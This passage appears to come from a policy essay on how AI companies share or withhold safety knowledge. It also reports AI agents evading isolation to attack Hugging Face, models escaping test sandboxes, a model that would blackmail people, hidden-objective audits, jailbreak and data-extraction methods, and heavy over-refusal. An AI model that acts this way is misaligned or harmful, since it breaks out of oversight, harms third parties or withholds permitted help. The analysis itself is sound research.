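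In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their safety tests on each other's models, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at resisting attempts to override their instructions, but refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. The companies exchanged reports of flaws in each other's models without having to explain how they trained their own.

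An outside evaluator can do similar work without giving competitors access to each other's unreleased systems. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests advanced AI, describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might act against those companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

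### Why developers hold back

METR's next major report on Anthropic was much less open. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

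Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic about the missing evidence. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She said the material was also highly sensitive commercially, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

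The missing evidence was about the speed of research and may not have included any alignment methods. But companies would have the same reason to keep an alignment method secret if it also made models more capable. One commenter on the closed-door essay gives the example of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that is too long or difficult for people to check unaided. A company that can do this well can also train its models on harder tasks, so it would probably not want to publish its methods by default.

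Keeping such a method secret may sometimes be safer. If publishing it would speed up every developer, they might all reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less time to prepare. But a company that only wants to protect its lead can give the same reason for secrecy. METR dealt with part of this problem by keeping the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and to say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

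Commercial value is a reason to withhold an alignment method even when the method adds nothing to capability. The closed-door essay cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. The essay also describes a 2025 study of self-driving cars by Sandhaus and colleagues, who found that companies kept to themselves the kind of crash data that airlines pool, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

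Embarrassment mainly discourages companies from publishing problems. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that a paper about a problem was much harder to get approved if it did not also offer a solution. Another commenter thought the press had punished Anthropic for disclosing that Claude might blackmail people, or contact the authorities about users it believed were breaking the law. Someone else replied that Anthropic seemed to present the second behavior as a feature. Anthropic's own report had called that behavior concerning, so the company may have suffered partly because people misread its disclosure.

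Misuse is a stronger reason to withhold some kinds of knowledge than others. Criminals can use a published jailbreak immediately, but few of them can train a large model, so a training method is less dangerous to publish. Still, a method that teaches a model good values could presumably teach it bad ones. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may be trained on descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

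Safety work often goes unpublished because writing a paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next experiment, and many results seem too small to justify the effort. The closed-door essay suggests that this accounts for most unpublished safety work, though its author relied partly on conversations with a few current and former employees and calls parts of the essay speculative. Two Anthropic researchers told the author that the company was generally willing to publish safety work, but that teams weighed its usefulness against the effort of writing it up. If lack of time is the main obstacle, paying people to write up results would help more than changing the law or the incentives to compete.

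Published papers also show what companies prefer to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4 percent of the papers it reviewed from corporate laboratories dealt with high-stakes uses and effects of AI, such as persuasion and misinformation. Only 6 percent of academic papers did, so commercial secrecy can explain little of why these topics are neglected.

Unpublished methods still spread through people. The closed-door essay quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Employees also change jobs. Jan Leike worked at DeepMind when he helped invent training on human feedback, later led alignment research at OpenAI, and has since co-written *Teaching Claude Why*. Amanda Askell was at OpenAI when she co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, and is now a lead author of Anthropic's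 constitution. This kind of sharing works best among companies that hire from the same pool of people, and it probably does not reach laboratories in China, according to the closed-door essay.

### Whether a method works on another company's models

Even a fully published method may fail when a competitor tries it. Kutasov and colleagues developed their method with Anthropic's training systems, tests and constitution. They warn that other companies' models may respond differently and that details they did not record may matter.

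Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. He was comparing how one company's models behave in different situations, so his finding does not show that methods fail to transfer between companies. But it makes transfer harder to confirm, because a competitor that copies a method and sees good results on a few tests may have fixed only the behavior that those tests measure.

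More encouraging evidence suggests that alignment methods can work across different developers' models. Training on human feedback worked for every major developer that tried it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translation tool works on open models as well as on Claude. Researchers have also trained open models from Meta and Alibaba on documents explaining a set of values, which affected how the models answered loosely related questions. The models were small and the values were toy examples, so the result is weak evidence about whether the largest models would keep good values under pressure.

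In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, measured the result and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practiced on.

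If this kind of research becomes routine, a rival could take the general idea behind a method and have its own agents adapt it overnight. The rival might also find the same method without help, in which case the inventor would gain less by keeping it secret. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can already measure. Agents would have no reliable score to improve on the harder problem of supervising an AI that knows more than its judges.

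The two-firm model can include doubt about transfer. Let *w* be the chance that A's method works on B's models. If B has to decide without trying it first, it gains by adopting only if

*w* × *d* × *M* > *K*

In the original example, a method that worked was worth $900 million to B and cost $400 million to adopt, so B would need *w* to be above 44 percent. If B puts *w* at 40 percent, it would turn the method down without a trial. But if a $20 million trial could show whether the method works, B should run it, because B has a 40 percent chance of a $500 million net gain. That chance is worth $200 million on average, or $180 million after the cost of the trial.

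A could make such a trial more likely by releasing its code, training examples and failed attempts along with the paper. The trial would also need tests that B had not used in training, because otherwise B could spend $400 million on a method that only taught its model to pass the tests.

### Competing on safety

Airlines have a norm against competing on safety, whereas Anthropic has tried to encourage such competition. Its head, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has always wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", and calls this a race to the top.

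*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how Anthropic's safety practices are supposed to spread to other companies. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. It also adopts responsible practices that attract talented people, and its rivals copy the practices to hire those people. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

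This approach can pay a company for both inventing a method and giving it away. Let *R* be what A gains in reputation, recruits and customers by publishing. A then shares if

*q* × *d* × *L* + *R* > *G*

In the version of the example where A withheld the method, sharing it would have been worth $150 million to A and cost it $200 million. A would share the method if publishing also brought it more than $50 million through better hiring and sales. Reputation drew entrants to the AES contest in much the same way.

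But if customers begin to choose AI models for their safety, a method that only one company has becomes more valuable, so *G* rises too. If *G* rose to $300 million, *R* would have to exceed $150 million. The race to the top therefore works best when people admire a company for sharing its safety methods, and worst when they simply buy from the safest company.

Commenters on the closed-door essay disagree about what customers would reward. One argues that a business buying AI cares about ordinary failures, such as unreliable answers, but has little reason to pay for a lower risk of global catastrophe, since everyone shares that benefit whichever supplier the business chooses. The author replies that the two kinds of risk are hard to separate, because a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes is a commercial nuisance and may also be a sign of a much worse problem.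 This gives companies a reason to work on faults that customers can notice today, but not on dangers that show no early signs.

The best evidence for the race to the top comes from company policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies now differ in their details but share several features, including conditions under which a company would halt development. Governments were also pressing companies to write these policies, so Anthropic's example can't fully explain why its rivals did so. Rivals can also copy a written promise much more easily than a training method.

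The strongest case for the aviation norm is that it keeps *G* low and spares the public from having to judge which airline is safest. But the norm works for airlines because regulators set a fairly high minimum standard for safety, and suppliers such as Sundstrand do much of the inventing and earn money from it. AI developers invent most of their own safety methods and face no comparable legal minimum. If they stopped competing on safety now, they would have less reason to look for better methods.

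AI developers could compete on some kinds of safety knowledge but not others. For example, a developer could take public credit for a new alignment method but agree not to use a rival's incident reports in its advertising. Companies would then have less reason to hide their failures, and researchers would still have a reason to publish their discoveries.

Amodei acknowledges another drawback of the race to the top. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Critics of Anthropic think this acceleration has done more harm than the company's influence has done good. Amodei thinks the company's record supports its strategy, but his evidence about recruitment is his own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. That evidence also concerns only practices that job candidates have heard of,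 since they can't ask a company to match an alignment method that Anthropic has kept secret.

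## Proposals to apply these arrangements to AI

Several groups want AI developers to copy the older industries more directly, through outside reports of flaws, shared records of near misses, public contests and an industry body that sets standards. Most of these proposals cover flaw reports and incident data, and hardly any would require a company to tell its rivals about a better way to train a model.

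### Flaw reports for AI models

Someone who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards may have no obvious place to report it. The company's terms of use may forbid the kind of test that revealed the flaw, and telling one company doesn't protect people who use other companies' chatbots.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system much like coordinated vulnerability disclosure. People who find flaws would report them on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not only conventional security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who kept to the rules. A coordinating center would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw. Finders would get credit for their work, and developers would hear about flaws before criminals exploited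 them.

The center matters because different developers' models share weaknesses. Developers train them on much of the same text, in similar ways, and sometimes on other models' answers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used small open models to find strings of text that made a model ignore its safeguards. The strings also worked for about two-thirds of the harmful requests they tried on Google's PaLM 2, whose internals they could not inspect. On Anthropic's Claude 2, the strings worked for only about 2 percent, so attacks that work on one model often work on others, but not always.

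Let *t* be the chance that a flaw in one developer's model also affects another's, and *n* the number of other developers. If the finder tells only one company, the chance that at least one other stays exposed is

1 − (1 − *t*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With five other developers, that is 67 percent even if *t* is only 20 percent. (This treats the developers as independent. If their models are very alike, a flaw is more likely to affect all of them or none.)

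AI flaws are also harder to fix. An engineer can usually fix a software flaw by correcting particular lines of code. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and engineers can rarely identify the few that need to change. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that ChatGPT would reproduce passages of its training text, including personal details, when asked to repeat a single word endlessly. They told OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and published 90 days later, the same period Project Zero gives software vendors. OpenAI could block that request, but the model would still have memorized the text, and a different request might extract it.

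A fixed deadline works badly for such a flaw. If no real fix exists by day 90, publishing the method gives criminals a tool that may work for a long time. The finder could instead publish which models have the flaw and how serious it is, and keep the working prompts private for longer. Unlike most software vendors, developers that run models on their own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once without giving attackers a patch to study. They can't do this for models that people have already downloaded.

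Companies may object that a promise not to sue would protect people who want to misuse a model. The rules of conduct largely deal with this, since a company could still act against anyone who broke them. A more serious objection is that a broad definition of a flaw would bring in complaints about any answer somebody disliked. A standard form makes reports quicker to sort, but it would not have spared curl's maintainers the worthless AI-written reports that led them to stop paying bounties.

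### A center for the organizations that use AI

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in 2025, proposed that the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The department would work with the National Cyber Director's office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The center would spread warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks.

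Individual industries have had centers like this since the late 1990s, but another could still be useful. A flaw in a popular model can affect a bank and a hospital on the same day, and a center that serves only banks will not warn the hospital.

Sharing should be fairly easy for these members. A bank loses almost nothing by warning a power company about a model they both use, because the two don't compete. The developer may dislike the publicity, but it does not control what its customers report. Members could still free ride, as Gordon and colleagues predicted for the older centers, because the plan did not require anyone to contribute. They may also hesitate to report an incident to a government department if another part of the government could punish them for it. The FAA addressed that fear among pilots by having NASA run its reporting system and promising not to use the reports against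 them.

### Pooled records of incidents

The AI Incident Database, the existing public collection of AI incidents, was inspired by aviation. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, explains that it gathers published accounts of harm caused by AI systems so that developers can avoid causing the same harms. Because it relies mainly on press reports, it contains few of the failures that companies noticed and fixed in private.

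Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, argues for something closer to NASA's confidential reporting system, so that people could describe close calls without fear of punishment. An engineer at an AI company might need more protection than a pilot does, because a report about a model that misbehaved in training might reveal how the company trains its models, while a pilot can report a confusing chart without revealing the airline's business secrets.

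California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law therefore doesn't cover most near misses, the kind of event that made the airlines' pool of reports useful.

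At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and said that requiring reports does not ensure that anyone can respond to them. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, but the Potomac collision supports its second point. The FAA had thousands of records of close encounters and did not act on them.

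### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, a large group of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot." No government body is required to investigate such events, as the NTSB is for aviation accidents, so the case shows how much voluntary arrangements can achieve.

METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. METR was much faster than the NTSB, which took about a year to complete its report on the Potomac collision.

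METR saw enough to reconstruct what the agents did and to judge why. But it is a nonprofit with no power to demand documents, so it depends on what a company agrees to show it. It was also investigating the agents, while some of the most important facts concerned OpenAI's managers. On September 29 *The New York Times* reported, from company emails, that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the break-in while executives pressed for faster testing, as Duball recounts in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. After an air crash, the NTSB examines both the crew's actions and the earlier decisions of airlines and regulators, and it can subpoena the records.

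Rivals could still learn from METR's account that agents may find ways to communicate when their developer believes they are isolated, and that a test's scoring system may itself become a target. None of this would help a competitor copy OpenAI's models. The lessons also applied to rivals because OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Any of these companies might have blamed its own case on a careless setup, but together the cases suggest a weakness in how the whole industry isolates its tests.

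The companies would need details of the holes to fix that weakness, but publishing a full description would also help attackers. The Forum's members, at least, could share the details through its private channel.

Lawsuits may make the next investigation harder. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, and on November 16 California sued it too, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can force OpenAI to hand over documents that METR could not get. But a company that expects lawsuits has good reason to say as little as possible to an investigator it doesn't have to cooperate with. In aviation, US law eases this conflict by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

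In *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*, Shneiderman (2016) proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board whose duties would include investigating failures. A government board might not be able to hire enough people who understand frontier models. The NTSB has a similar shortage, so it borrows engineers from the manufacturers and airlines involved in an accident and directs their work. These engineers have an interest in the outcome, so a board that relies on them needs enough experts of its own to notice when they leave something out.

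### Contests for safeguards and alignment

Researchers have run small contests with some of the features of the AES competition. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which teams designed defenses to stop a language model from revealing a secret phrase. The teams then attacked one another's entries and broke every defense at least once. Everyone could agree on whether an attack had worked by checking whether it had extracted the phrase.

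Later contests used commercial models. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new safeguard against dangerous chemistry questions. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them using the same method on every level, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the public made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. Many of the attacks that worked on one model also worked on others.

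These events copied the part of the AES contest in which people looked for weaknesses in the submissions. The developers learned where their safeguards were weak, but they did not have to publish the designs, and no judge chose one for everyone to use. A contest that spread a new method would need several things that the AI field lacks.

| | AES | Safeguards against misuse | Alignment methods |
|---|---|---|---|
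| What counts as a break | Any attack that takes less work than trying every key | A forbidden answer, if the judges agree on what to forbid | Bad behavior that the method should have prevented, which may appear only outside the test |
| What an attacker needs | The specification and a computer | An account and permission to attack | The trained model, and often a look inside it |
| What an entrant must publish | The whole design | The design of the filters, but not the protected model | The training method, examples and code |

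Even for safeguards, a break is partly a matter of degree. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time someone attacks it. The chance that *m* independent attacks all fail to get through is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If *p* is one in 10,000, there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 attacks will all fail. At that rate, a company that faced 10 million attacks a day would let through about 1,000. The organizers would therefore have to decide what failure rate is acceptable for each kind of harm, because a rate that is acceptable for rude jokes would be far too high for help with a biological weapon.

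Alignment is harder to judge because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, offers a partial solution. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model as a customer would, failed.

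An organizer could plant faults in an open model in the same way, let teams submit methods for removing them, and reward other teams for finding any that remained. Academics could enter for the publications, as they did with AES. But planted faults may be easier to remove than ones that arise by accident, and a method that works on an open model may fail on a much larger one. A neutral tester such as CAISI could try the best entries on frontier models, so companies would not have to open those models to their rivals. Companies would still have to volunteer the models and computing power.

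### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could settle some of these questions, such as which tests a model should pass. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly proposed an American-led standards body on July 14, 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He wanted it modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates US stockbrokers, rather than set up as a new federal agency. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks before Amodei's essay of September 12. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*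 (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government to take part in their planned AI safety organization. The White House drafted an order for a joint body but shelved it after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

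As 李 describes the plan, the authority would support outside tests of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices and set qualifications for auditors. A member would therefore have to let testers use unreleased models and show auditors how it keeps its promises, but it would not have to tell anyone how to train a safer model. Rivals could learn from one another's incident reports only if the authority circulated them among its members.

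The working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

The plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI companies' body would have no government oversight and that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers. A member that disliked a rule could presumably leave. The companies' incentives to stay would be customers' trust and the hope of avoiding stricter laws. Bill Gates and others have said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

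Competitors worry that the founders will write rules to suit themselves. 李 reports that the working group did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first, though it might do so once their models reached a level of ability set by the authority. Developers of open models might then be subject to rules that they had no part in writing, including some they could not follow. For example, a requirement to monitor every user would rule out models that people can download. The cost of tests also weighs more on small companies. If tests cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of sales for a company with $50 billion in sales, and 20 percent for one with $100 million.

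The group's plan to exempt less capable models would address the complaint about cost, but not the one about who writes the rules. NIST avoided the second complaint in the AES contest by publishing its draft requirements and inviting anyone to comment, and the authority could easily do the same.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies aimed to launch the group at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The group was still only a plan in early December.

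### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has been in effect since September 29, 2026, but it asks for less. (President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and uses it for AI in general.) webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted:

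1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

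Almost all the information stays inside the company. The auditor sees some of it, but the accord does not require the company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to competitors. The companies promise to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices, which is the only channel between them. Those meetings could spread knowledge about controls and tests, but each company would still decide whether to mention a new alignment method.

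The accord does include two important companies that the other arrangements leave out: the maker of Grok, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta, which the planned authority does not expect to assess at first. They may have signed because the accord committed them to little. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it only "morally binding."

Supporters think companies understand their own models best and that customers will punish companies that break their word. Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, replied that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the danger, because the harm from unsafe decisions falls on the public. Customers can punish a broken promise only if they learn of it, and the accord lets companies keep bad audits private.

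A voluntary agreement can't shut rivals out of the market, since a company that never signed it can sell whatever it likes. The risk would arise if the agreement's standards became law, which the signatories wrote may eventually make sense. Such a law would also bind companies that had not attended the signatories' meetings, and requiring independent board committees and outside auditors would burden a startup much more than Google.

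Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*; Duball). It was still voluntary in early December 2026. Trump had told foreign leaders on November 19 that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation," so the White House looked unlikely to propose a federal law based on the accord.
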